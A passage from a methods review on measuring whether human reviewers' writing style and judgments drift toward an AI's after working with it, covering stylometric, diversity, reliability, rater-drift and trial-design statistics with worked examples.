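A list made with one model may not suit another. Juzek's English ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one from Anthropic's Haiku but only 0.46 with one from Google's Gemini, where 1 means identical rankings. A drift study should therefore make its own list from the reference model, using reviews that people in the same field wrote before they had AI.

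Burrows's Delta, a method scholars use to work out who wrote a disputed text, relies on common words such as "the" and "but", usually 50 to 500 of them according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026). *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) reports that how often a writer uses these words depends little on topic and is difficult to control. A reviewer who takes care to avoid "delve" is therefore still unlikely to keep track of how often she uses "but".

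Researchers first express each word's rate as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average in a reference collection of texts. Delta is the average gap between the reviewer's z-scores and the AI's over m words:

Delta = (1/m) Σ |zᵢ(reviewer) − zᵢ(AI)|

The invented figures below are uses per 1,000 words, with only three words to keep the example short.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Reviewer, year one | Reviewer, year two | AI |
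|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 (8) | 56 | 60 | 68 |
| "but" | 5 (1) | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| "this" | 8 (2) | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In year one, the gaps are 1.5, 3 and 1 standard deviations, so Delta is 1.83. In year two, they are 1, 2.5 and 0.5, so Delta falls to 1.33, which means the reviewer's style has moved closer to the AI's.

A reviewer whose writing has moved closer to an AI's style may only have become more formal. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries both resembled human Wikipedia entries more than human essays. Researchers can check for this by also calculating Delta between her reviews and text from comparison models, and between her reviews and formal human prose from before 2022. If she has moved toward all of them equally, the AI she works with is a less likely cause.

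### Resemblance between reviewers

A common diversity index uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Researchers average the similarity over every pair of reviews of the same case. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* for 60 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average was 0.811 for the conference's human reviews and 0.882 for AI-written reviews. Human reviews of different papers still scored 0.470, because all reviews have something in common.

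Embeddings combine wording, topic and content in one figure. To measure the variety of opinions more directly, researchers can record which faults reviewers raise and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread. If pᵢ is the share of reviewers who name fault i as the most serious one, then:

entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number of views = e^H

The effective number is 1 if everyone names the same fault and 4 if the panel divides equally among four faults. The table below uses invented data to show the choices of ten reviewers in year one and two possible outcomes in year two. The AI names the overstated conclusion as the most serious fault.

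| Most serious fault | Year one | Year two, outcome A | Year two, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing comparison | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Small sample | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Weak statistics | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Overstated conclusion (the AI's choice) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Effective number of views | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Share who agree with the AI | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In outcome A, the reviewers have become more alike without moving toward the AI, while in outcome B they have moved toward it but are as varied as before. A journal that tracked only diversity would worry about A and miss B. It would also need to keep the panel the same size, because the effective number tends to be too low when the panel is small.

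Indices can also give conflicting results on real texts. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The rewritten essays varied 70% to 78% less in how they linked their ideas, but varied more in the range of perspectives they covered. They moved toward essays the model had written by itself, but also in a direction away from both the students' essays and the model's.

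*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared college admissions essays written before and after ChatGPT's release, using essays from 372,793 applicants. Vocabulary became more varied but ideas became less varied, so measuring only vocabulary would have led to the opposite conclusion from measuring only ideas.

### Studies of text that AI may have written

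Drift concerns what people write without AI, but most large studies use texts that AI may have written or edited. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), later published in Nature Human Behaviour (2026). They tracked how much writing varied in complexity from month to month, starting in 2018, for most of these texts: about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts.

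Variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, but only the news articles showed a clear sudden drop. Variation in the abstracts had already been declining for years, and by a rough calculation the decline became almost three times as steep after the release. The share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variation for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news.

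The monthly figures include AI-written texts, so the whole decline could come from people running their drafts through a chatbot, even if everyone's unaided writing stayed the same. When Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT, the variation in complexity fell by about a fifth to a half in most of the comparisons they highlight. The index also measures only how much texts differ from one another, so it can't show whether they moved toward the AI's style.

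Juzek's news study does measure movement toward AI style, but it has the same authorship problem. For each of the 34 languages, Juzek tracked the 20 words that the model overused most. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more frequent on average, while words that the model and people used equally often became 4.5% less frequent. Use of the AI-favoured words rose in 26 languages, including by 25.5% in English, but fell by about a third in Persian. With 50 words per language instead of 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

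The mix of news sources varied from year to year, and Juzek lacked the information to adjust for it. Some of the words were also already becoming slowly more common before ChatGPT. The comparison with other words makes AI a plausible cause of the faster rise afterwards, but journalists may have pasted in AI text without changing how they write unaided.

Writing can also become more uniform for reasons other than chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well programs could identify scientists' native languages from their English papers. The programs' scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over three periods, but most of the fall came before chatbots, around the time machine translation improved. The later fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

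de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared creative work done with and without AI. Work done with AI was more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation.

Most of this evidence concerns work that people made with the AI, but a few of the 19 studies gave people new tasks afterwards. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the similarity between people's work carried over to these tasks, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. It is the part of their analysis most relevant to drift, though it doesn't show whether people's ideas moved toward the AI's.

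### Speech and supervised tasks

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing, because people in conversation can't easily paste in a chatbot's words. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, before and after 2022. Use of twenty words that models overuse rose by about 23% on a weighted average, while use of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance. The changes varied by word, with "surpass" more than doubling and "crucial" falling by a quarter.

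Conference talks are less reliable because speakers may read from a script. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that AI-style words such as "significant" had become more common in machine-learning talks, but AI may have helped write some of those talks.

The largest study of speech is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, selected with an audio classifier that was about 90% accurate at recognising spontaneous speech. For each word, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was 44% above its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured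 most, 28 rose and 8 fell, but the evidence was clear for only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls.

When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false ChatGPT release dates earlier than the real one, the words ChatGPT favours showed no overall rise. This is good evidence that the change is connected with ChatGPT, but some speakers may have picked up the words from articles or from one another rather than from a chatbot. AI-favoured words could therefore spread to reviewers at a hospital or journal who have never used the AI.

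Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly varied which of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", the chatbot used for things in the pictures. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

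Because the words were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's unaided language, at least for a few minutes. But saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't reflect a change of opinion.

### Why style is weak evidence about judgment

A style index would flag a reviewer who has adopted an AI's vocabulary, even if she still rejects the same papers as before and is no worse a check on the AI. A reviewer who now raises the AI's objections and gives its verdicts has become a worse check, but the index would miss her if she still writes in her own voice.

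The trial at the ICML conference provides some evidence that the text of reviews can change without verdicts changing. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers allowed limited help from language models wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer than those under a ban, but about 27% of papers were accepted under either policy. The trial is a weak test because many reviewers broke the ban and because equal acceptance rates can hide different decisions on individual papers.

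Verdicts may change along with the text. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which AI-assisted reviews at ICLR scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. The reviewers who chose to use AI may have been more generous anyway. In either case, researchers need to measure verdicts directly.

Baumann and colleagues' results suggest how verdicts in peer review might drift toward AI. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.1 from a Claude-based reviewer and 7.3 from a GPT-based one. Human and AI scores correlated at only 0.15, so people and AI often disagreed about which papers were better. Reviewers who drifted toward these systems might give higher scores, rank papers more like the AI does, or both. Higher scores alone would be weak evidence of drift, as would any other shift in threshold.

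### Coding what reviewers say

Researchers can get closer to judgment by coding the content of each review, meaning which faults it raises, in what order and with what verdict. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, shows how to do the first part on a large scale. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the faults in each of about 510,000 conference and journal reviews. It then grouped faults from reviews of the same paper if the same correction would answer them. Gusev defined the overlap between two reviews as:

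overlap = number of shared faults / number of faults in the review that raises fewer

If one review raises eight faults and another raises five, and one of the five is also among the eight, the overlap is 20%. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Between the same two years, the average number of new faults that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

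The overlap in faults nearly doubled between the two years, while the embedding similarity of whole reviews rose only from 0.65 to 0.66 on Gusev's scale. Measuring embedding similarity alone would have missed most of the change. AI wording explains little of the overlap. When Gusev had a model polish or rewrite older human reviews without changing their points, overlap rose by only 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points.

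Much of the rise in overlap coincided with AI-written text. An AI detector flagged 62.7% of the reviews for 2027, up from 44.6% the year before. But overlap between pairs of unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take points from a language model and write them up in their own words, which no text detector could recognise. Drift or causes unrelated to AI could also produce this pattern. Since nobody supervised the reviewers, these data can't show which explanation is right.

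A drift study can use this method to compare people's unaided reviews from supervised sessions with the stored AI reviews of the same cases. People or a model would list the faults in each review without knowing who wrote it or when. They should then match faults using the lists instead of the full reviews, so that AI-sounding prose is less likely to sway them.

The most informative matches are again on the AI's errors, such as a complaint that a paper lacks an analysis it actually contains. Suppose reviewers in year one repeat 5% of the AI's mistaken criticisms and 5% of a comparison set of mistakes that other people made but the AI did not. If the figures in year two are 15% and 5%, general carelessness is unlikely to explain the increase, because it would have raised both figures.

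The order in which a reviewer lists faults can reveal a change that a count would miss. She might raise the same four faults in both years but move the AI's main objection from last place to first. If she also changes her verdict from "accept" to "reject", matching the AI's, the shift in emphasis has affected her decision. Researchers can score verdicts with the measures of agreement and distance described earlier.

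The parts of a paper that a reviewer criticizes may also indicate drift toward AI. Gusev cites research in which AI reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of such criticisms rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Those reviewers may have had AI help, but a supervised study could use the same marker, which doesn't depend on wording.

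Using a language model to code reviews saves a lot of work but introduces errors. Gusev checked the lists of faults against human labels and found that they covered about 95% of the faults people had marked. The grouping step had no human labels, so Gusev could compare it only with other models. On a test sample, average overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on which model did the coding. A drift study should therefore code every review with the same version of one model, preferably not the reference model, and have people check a sample of the matches.

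### Length, topic, templates and avoided words

Changes in review length can distort both kinds of index. Suppose the AI raises eight faults and a reviewer raises six, two of which match the AI's. The overlap is 33% of the reviewer's faults. If she raises only four the next year and two still match, the overlap rises to 50%. A simple count of shared faults tends to rise with length instead, because a longer review has more chances to match. Gusev checked the main results by comparing only pairs of reviews with the same numbers of faults.

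The usual problem with word rates is too little text. In Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, the 20 AI-favoured words together appeared about 220 times per million words after 2022. At that rate, a reviewer who wrote 50 reviews of 400 words would use them four or five times, and a 23% rise would add about one use. Reviews may contain more of these words than podcasts do, because they are more common in formal writing than in conversation, but a single reviewer's rate will still be very noisy. Researchers should use a longer list or report the result for the whole panel.

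Topic affects these measures because different cases have different faults and call for different words. Using matched or repeated cases largely solves this problem. For Delta, it also helps to leave out words that appear in only a few of the texts, as *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) does.

A drift study should keep the same review form throughout, because a form can make reviewers raise the same points. In 2023, ICLR's form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, and overlap was higher that year than in 2022 or 2024. Deleting the field's contents reduced overlap by 1.1 percentage points, while deleting a different field from the 2024 reviews reduced it by 0.2. ICLR changed its form again for 2027 to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses. That may have contributed to the large rise in overlap, although overlap had also risen at other conferences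 and journals.

People may avoid words that they associate with AI. In Yakura and colleagues' study, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become widely known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models were using it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" attracted less attention and stayed above their comparisons.

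A reviewer who stops writing "delve" may still raise the same objections as the AI, so a drop in AI-favoured words isn't evidence that her judgment has become more independent. Researchers should keep the word list private, include words that have had little publicity, and report Delta alongside the word-list results.

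## Telling drift from reviewers' ordinary inconsistency

Experts who judge the same case twice sometimes give different answers, whether or not they have used AI. If a panel's answers to a set of anchor cases are closer to the AI's this year than last, researchers need to know how much the answers would have changed without the AI. They can estimate this by asking reviewers to judge some cases twice, a few weeks apart, before the AI is introduced.

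### Rating the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. A language model wrote six of the ideas in each round. The seventh was a summary of a published paper close to the researcher's own field. It appeared in both rounds, but participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

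In the original version of the paper, the average rating that 57 people gave the repeated idea rose by 0.61 points (P = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large about five times in 1,000). In the revised version, which covers 63 people, the rise is 0.44 points (P = 0.121). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data fit both no change and a rise of a full point.

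Six people made most of the difference, if the original 57 are all among the 63. By a rough calculation from the two sets of figures, the other six moved by about five points each, some up and some down, and fell by a little over a point on average. That would fit an original analysis that left out people with extreme changes. In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues exclude nobody from the main analysis and show what happens under several common rules for removing outliers:

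| Whom the rule excludes | People excluded | Average rise | P value | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.44 | 0.121 | 0.59 |
| Anyone 2.5 or more standard deviations from the average change | 1 | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.67 |
| Anyone further outside the middle half of changes than that half is wide | 3 | 0.48 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| Anyone 2 or more standard deviations from the average change | 4 | 0.41 | 0.064 | 0.74 |

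A researcher could defend any of these rules, but only one gives a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Researchers who choose a rule after seeing the data can therefore choose whether the result is statistically significant. Excluding the people whose ratings changed most also makes the rest look more consistent, as the last column shows.

Outlier rules are especially risky in a drift study, because the reviewers who changed most may be the ones who drifted. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments, a minority of people made most of the errors that persisted after the AI was removed, and an outlier rule could have excluded some of those people. It is safer to exclude reviewers only for reasons unrelated to the size of their change, such as an abandoned session, and to write those reasons down before the first session. If researchers worry about extreme values, they can commit in advance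 to a rank-based test, which limits the influence of those values without dropping anyone.

The revised figures are better evidence that the raters were inconsistent than that their standards moved. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the changes could be explained by the order of the ideas, the quality of the ideas before the repeated one, the time of day or the length of the gap, and none clearly explained them. They also had a separate group of 24 people rate the same seven ideas in both rounds. Those ratings rose by only 0.13 points, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that familiarity with the survey doesn't raise scores. But the confidence interval extends to 0.51, so familiarity could still account for the whole 0.44-point rise. The study didn't test whether people's ratings moved toward an AI's ratings of the same idea.

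### How far one reviewer has to move

Test-retest reliability measures how well a repeated test preserves the differences between people. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

In the revised study, reliability is 0.586, so about 59% of the variation in ratings of the repeated ideas reflects lasting differences and the other 41% is inconsistency. Reliability also varied with the question reviewers were asked. On a related scale, it was about 0.6 for an idea's originality but below 0.3 for its clarity, so a study tracking clarity ratings would have much noisier data.

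Reliability can be low because people are similar to one another, even if each person is fairly consistent. *Quantifying test-retest reliability using the intraclass correlation coefficient and the SEM* (Weir, 2005) illustrates this with two invented groups of eight weightlifters who do squats on two days, with identical changes between days in both groups. Reliability is 0.95 in the group whose strength varies widely but only about 0.55 in the group of similar lifters, because the same error is a larger share of the total variation when people differ less. A panel of specialists with the same training could have low reliability for the same reason.

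High reliability doesn't rule out drift either. In another of Weir's examples, the lifters improve by 16 kilograms on average, yet one version of the reliability statistic is still 0.998 because it isn't affected by changes that everyone shares. Researchers should report the average change alongside reliability.

To judge whether one person has changed, researchers need the size of the error in the units of the scale. The standard error of measurement is the typical random error in a single rating. With two ratings per person, it can be calculated from the standard deviation of the differences between them:

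standard error of measurement = standard deviation of differences / √2

The minimal detectable change is the smallest change in one person that random error would rarely produce:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The 1.96 covers 95% of a bell curve, and the √2 accounts for error in both ratings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the standard error of measurement is 1.585 points, so the minimal detectable change is 1.96 × √2 × 1.585, or 4.39 points. If a researcher's rating of an idea rose from 5 in one round to 9 in the next, the change would still be within the range of ordinary inconsistency.

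Even a change above the limit is weak evidence of drift if researchers test many reviewers and pick out those who exceed it. Among 63 people with no real change, about three would exceed 4.39 points by chance. A hospital that used this limit to identify reviewers who had drifted would wrongly flag a few each time it ran the test.

Giving each reviewer more anchor cases lowers the limit. If errors on different cases are independent, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, to about 1 point for an average over 20 cases and 0.44 points for an average over 100. When a reviewer's real shift equals the limit, the measured shift will exceed it only about half the time, so reliably detecting small shifts in individuals takes even more cases.

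### How many reviewers a study needs

Averaging over people also reduces noise, which makes it much easier to detect a shift in a whole panel than in one member. The number of reviewers required, each judging one anchor case twice, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of differences)² / (shift)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. In the Duke study, the standard deviation of differences is 1.585 × √2, or about 2.24 points. Detecting a shift of 0.44 points would therefore require about 200 reviewers (n = 7.84 × 5.02 / 0.194). With 63 reviewers, a study would detect such a shift only about a third of the time.

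A shift of 0.44 points is about 0.18 standard deviations of the ratings, close to 0.2, which is a sensible size to plan for. Few hospitals could find 200 specialists for supervised sessions, but hospitals could ask fewer specialists to judge more cases. The table gives the approximate number of reviewers needed under two assumptions about how evenly the shift is spread.

| Anchor cases per reviewer | Every reviewer shifts by 0.44 points | Shifts average 0.44 points but vary, with a standard deviation of 1 point |
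|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 204 |
| 5 | 41 | 73 |
| 10 | 20 | 57 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 |

The figures in the middle column are too optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that all reviewers shift equally and that a reviewer's errors on different cases are unrelated. If some reviewers drift and others don't, as in the tissue experiments, having each reviewer judge more cases improves the estimate of that reviewer's shift but gives no information about reviewers outside the sample. If the shift varies across reviewers with a standard deviation of 1 point, the study needs about 40 reviewers, however many cases each one judges.

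Errors within a session are also likely to be correlated. A reviewer who is tired or in a generous mood may raise all 20 ratings together, and averaging over the cases won't remove that shift. Spreading the anchor cases over several days helps. The formula doesn't account for events that affect the whole panel, such as a new guideline, so researchers also need a comparison group.

The shift must also be about the same size on every case. If reviewers drift mainly on the type of case the AI gets wrong, adding easy cases lowers the average shift and can make the study less sensitive. The extra cases should be ones where the reviewers and the AI could plausibly differ.

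More consistent ratings also reduce the number of reviewers needed. If reliability in the Duke study had been 0.80 instead of 0.59, with the same overall spread of ratings, about 100 reviewers would have been enough. Clearer definitions of the points on a scale might achieve part of that improvement in reliability.

Another result from the Duke study shows that a drift correction based on one anchor case can be noisy enough to hide a real effect. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match people's ratings and used it to choose the AI-written ideas for the next round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. The researchers then subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, which left −0.16 points, and concluded that the gain had disappeared. But the confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the gain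 could still be real. The corrected changes had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and most of that probably came from the single repeated idea.

### Why the most independent reviewers seem to drift

Suppose a hospital worries about losing its most independent reviewers, so it picks the ten who agreed least with the AI last year and tests them again. They will probably agree with it more this time, even if none of them has drifted. Some had low scores because they really do judge differently from the AI, but others happened to have an unusual session, and those people will tend to return to their normal level. This is regression to the mean. If nothing has changed, the expected score at the next test is:

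expected score = panel average + reliability × (first score − panel average)

If a panel's reviewers agree with the AI on 80% of cases on average, and one reviewer agrees on only 70%, her expected score next time is higher even if her judgment hasn't changed. When the reliability of these scores is 0.6, her expected score is 80 − 0.6 × 10, or 74%, so she would appear to have moved four points toward the AI. Reviewers who agreed with the AI most would appear to move away from it.

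Choosing which cases to retest can produce the same illusion. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the AI on 80 of 100 cases in both years, but changes her answer on ten of them, five in each direction. If researchers retest only the 20 cases on which she first disagreed with the AI, they will find that she now agrees on five. When there are only two possible answers, any change on those 20 cases must be toward the AI. The five cases on which she moved away from it are among the 80 they didn't retest.

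*Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only people chosen for their baseline score. The simplest protection is to retest everyone on every anchor case. If that is impractical, researchers can choose reviewers using one session and use a separate session as the baseline for measuring change. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, an article on trials of pain treatments, suggests several assessments before treatment, since patients may enter a trial during an unusually bad spell.

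Adding cases the AI is known to get wrong doesn't cause this problem, as long as researchers identify them from confirmed outcomes and not from the reviewers' answers. The reviewers' random errors then don't affect the selection.

### What exam boards do about changing examiners

Exam boards have studied rater drift for decades, because an essay should get the same grade whether it is marked in June or July. Rater drift usually means that an examiner has become stricter or more lenient. A common check is to have examiners rescore old scripts, which serve as anchor cases.

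*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains that the way exam boards choose scripts to rescore can create false drift. Suppose examiners fail 800 scripts out of 1,000 and pass 200. If other examiners with the same standards marked them all again, perhaps 80 fails would become passes and 80 passes would become fails, leaving the pass rate at 20%. But suppose the board rescores only 100 fails and 100 passes, to have enough of each. Then 10 fails become passes and 40 passes become fails, so the pass rate in the sample drops from 50% to 35%. Marking seems to have become much stricter, although the standards are the same.

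Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by looking at each original score separately. Boards often have two examiners mark the same essay in the original session. If the second examiner failed 40% of the essays that the first had passed, and examiners a year later also fail 40% of such essays, standards haven't changed. In a simulation of 78,750 combinations of conditions, only this kind of analysis worked properly. A drift study that chooses anchor cases by reviewers' original answers should do the same, comparing later answers with repeat judgments from before the AI arrived.

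For larger sets of scores, researchers use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each examiner together. To look for drift, they let each examiner's severity differ from one period to another. A simple version is:

ln (Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − βᵣₜ − dₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of a score of k, θ is the quality of the work, βᵣₜ is the severity of examiner r in period t, and dₖ is the difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to k. If an examiner's severity rises by 0.5, the odds that she gives the higher of two neighbouring scores rather than the lower fall by about 40% on any piece of work.

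Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tested procedures based on this model on simulated examiners. The procedures were useful for finding examiners whose scores had moved gradually toward the middle or the ends of the scale, at least when the change was moderate or large. They were much worse at detecting the effects of practice and fatigue, succeeding more than half the time only when those effects were very large. Myford and Wolfe, in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed marks from the 2002 US Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some examiners' accuracy changed as the marking went on, and others began to use parts of the scale differently.

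These methods show that an examiner has changed but not why. *Formulation of Grade Response Multilevel DRIFT Model* makes this criticism of Myford and Wolfe's approach, which gives each examiner's severity in each period. The models also don't include an AI's answers, so if an AI raised a reviewer's scores on some cases and lowered them on others, the models might show no change, or only a loss of accuracy.

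To detect movement toward the AI, researchers could add a term for the AI's error on each case:

ln (Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − βᵣₜ + γᵣₜ a − dₖ

Here a is the AI's stored score minus the correct one, and γᵣₜ is how strongly the reviewer's scores in that period lean in the direction of the AI's error. If γ rises from 0 to 0.3, the reviewer's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores go up by 35% on cases the AI scores one point too high and down by 26% on cases it scores one point too low. A general change in strictness would alter β instead.

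The correct scores must come from confirmed outcomes or from experts outside the panel, since scores based on the panel's own later judgments would already include any drift. Researchers must also hold θ constant for each anchor case. If they re-estimated the quality of the cases each year and the whole panel had drifted, the drift could appear as a change in the cases. Even then, γ for a single reviewer will be noisy, so it makes sense to estimate a panel average first. A rise in γ is evidence of drift, but something other than exposure to the AI could have caused it.

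### Checking every month

A hospital that wants early warning may test its reviewers every month instead of once a year. If it uses the usual 5% cut-off each time and the monthly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing 20 reviewers separately would produce about 12 false alarms a year. Comparing every month with the same baseline makes the results less independent, which lowers the 46% somewhat, but if agreement happened to be unusually low in the baseline session, every later month will look like drift.

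Factories use control charts to deal with the same problem when they monitor a production line. The hospital would plot the panel's average movement toward the AI each month and raise an alarm only if it was more than three standard errors above the baseline. Chance alone would trigger an alarm about once in 740 months. But the chart is slow to detect small shifts. If the panel moved by one standard error and stayed there, the alarm would take 44 months on average to go off.

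A cumulative chart finds small, lasting shifts sooner because it adds up the evidence from month to month:

Sₜ = max (0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the month's movement toward the AI in standard errors, and S starts at 0. If zₜ is 1.5, 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0 in the first four months, S goes to 1.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0. With an alarm at 5, the chart takes about ten months on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard error, and false alarms are no more common than with the simpler chart. But any error in the baseline also adds to S every month, so the hospital should set the baseline by averaging several sessions held before the AI arrives. Monthly sessions also call for rotating lists of cases.

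A study with a fixed end date can instead test for drift on a preset schedule, for example after 6, 12, 18 and 24 months with significance cut-offs of 0.5%, 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The cut-offs add up to 5%, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even though all four tests share a baseline. The later cut-offs are looser because drift has had longer to build up. Researchers have to fix the dates and cut-offs before the study begins and can't add a test because a result looks interesting.

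An alarm under either system is a reason to look again, first for changes in the cases, the answer form or the image format. The shift measured in the month that set off the alarm is probably an overestimate, because that month stood out partly by chance. A new session with fresh cases gives a fairer estimate.

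## Comparing exposed and unexposed reviewers over time

A panel's judgments can move closer to an AI's for reasons unrelated to using it, such as a new guideline. Researchers can't observe how exposed reviewers would have judged without the AI, so they estimate how much of the shift comes from exposure by comparing them with similar reviewers who have not used it. Wang and Baiocchi set out which comparisons to make and how to randomly assign people to them.

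### Four effects of working with an AI

Wang and Baiocchi's framework depends on whether a reviewer had AI help on earlier cases and whether she has it on the current one. Let Y(past, now) be the average outcome in a given period, such as the share of correct decisions, if every reviewer had that history. A 1 means help (on every earlier case, or on the current one) and a 0 means none. In this simplified notation, the four effects are:

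global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

immediate effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

habituation effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

skilling effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The global effect is the difference between always having the AI's help and never having it. The immediate effect is the difference the help makes the first time a reviewer receives it. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier experience with the AI makes to how reviewers work with it. The skilling effect is the difference between reviewers who have just lost the AI and reviewers who never had it. The invented figures below show all four effects in the same month.

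| Help on earlier cases | Help on this case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% |
| No | Yes | 88% |
| Yes | Yes | 85% |
| Yes | No | 77% |

The global effect is 5 points, the sum of an immediate effect of 8 and a habituation effect of −3. The skilling effect is also −3. Reporting only the global effect would hide that the AI helped more at first and that reviewers' unaided performance had declined.

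Wang and Baiocchi point out that a benefit can shrink in this way because reviewers accept too much bad advice or start to ignore good advice. They recommend interviews to find out which. Scoring agreement with the AI would also help, since agreement rises when reviewers accept more advice and falls when they ignore it.

### From skill to drift

To measure drift, researchers can replace the outcome "the decision was correct" with "the unaided decision matches the silently recorded AI answer". This adapts Wang and Baiocchi's framework, because they present the skilling effect as a test of whether people make better or worse decisions after losing the AI. The step is short, however. They already use matches with the AI's answer, which they call Q, to describe how people respond to advice. With Q as the outcome:

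drift caused by exposure = Q(1, 0) − Q(0, 0)

If reviewers who have just lost access to the AI match its hidden answers on 80% of cases, and reviewers who never had access match them on 76%, exposure has moved reviewers four percentage points toward the AI. The immediate effect now measures how much reviewers rely on the AI when they first use it, and the habituation effect measures whether that reliance grows.

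The skilling effect is a difference between exposed and unexposed reviewers at one date, while drift is a change over time. Random assignment links the two because it gives both groups the same expected agreement with AI at the start. If a new guideline then raises everyone's agreement by six points, the rise cancels out when the groups are compared, leaving only the part of the drift that exposure caused.

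Researchers should also calculate the skilling effect for correctness. If exposure raises agreement with the AI by four points and accuracy by three, reviewers have probably learned something useful from the AI. If it raises agreement by four points but lowers accuracy by two, they are probably picking up the AI's mistakes. Even when agreement and accuracy both rise, researchers should calculate the effect separately for the cases the AI gets wrong.

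### The stepped double wedge

Measuring each effect requires reviewers with a different history of AI use. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, people begin treatment at different, randomly chosen dates. Wang and Baiocchi's stepped double wedge adds people who start with the treatment and lose it at random dates, and people who always or never have it. The grid shows a version with eight reviewers and four periods.

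| Reviewer | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always) | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Ben (stops in period 4) | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Cara (stops in period 3) | AI | AI | – | – |
| Dev (stops in period 2) | AI | – | – | – |
| Eva (starts in period 2) | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Finn (starts in period 3) | – | – | AI | AI |
| Gita (starts in period 4) | – | – | – | AI |
| Hal (never) | – | – | – | – |

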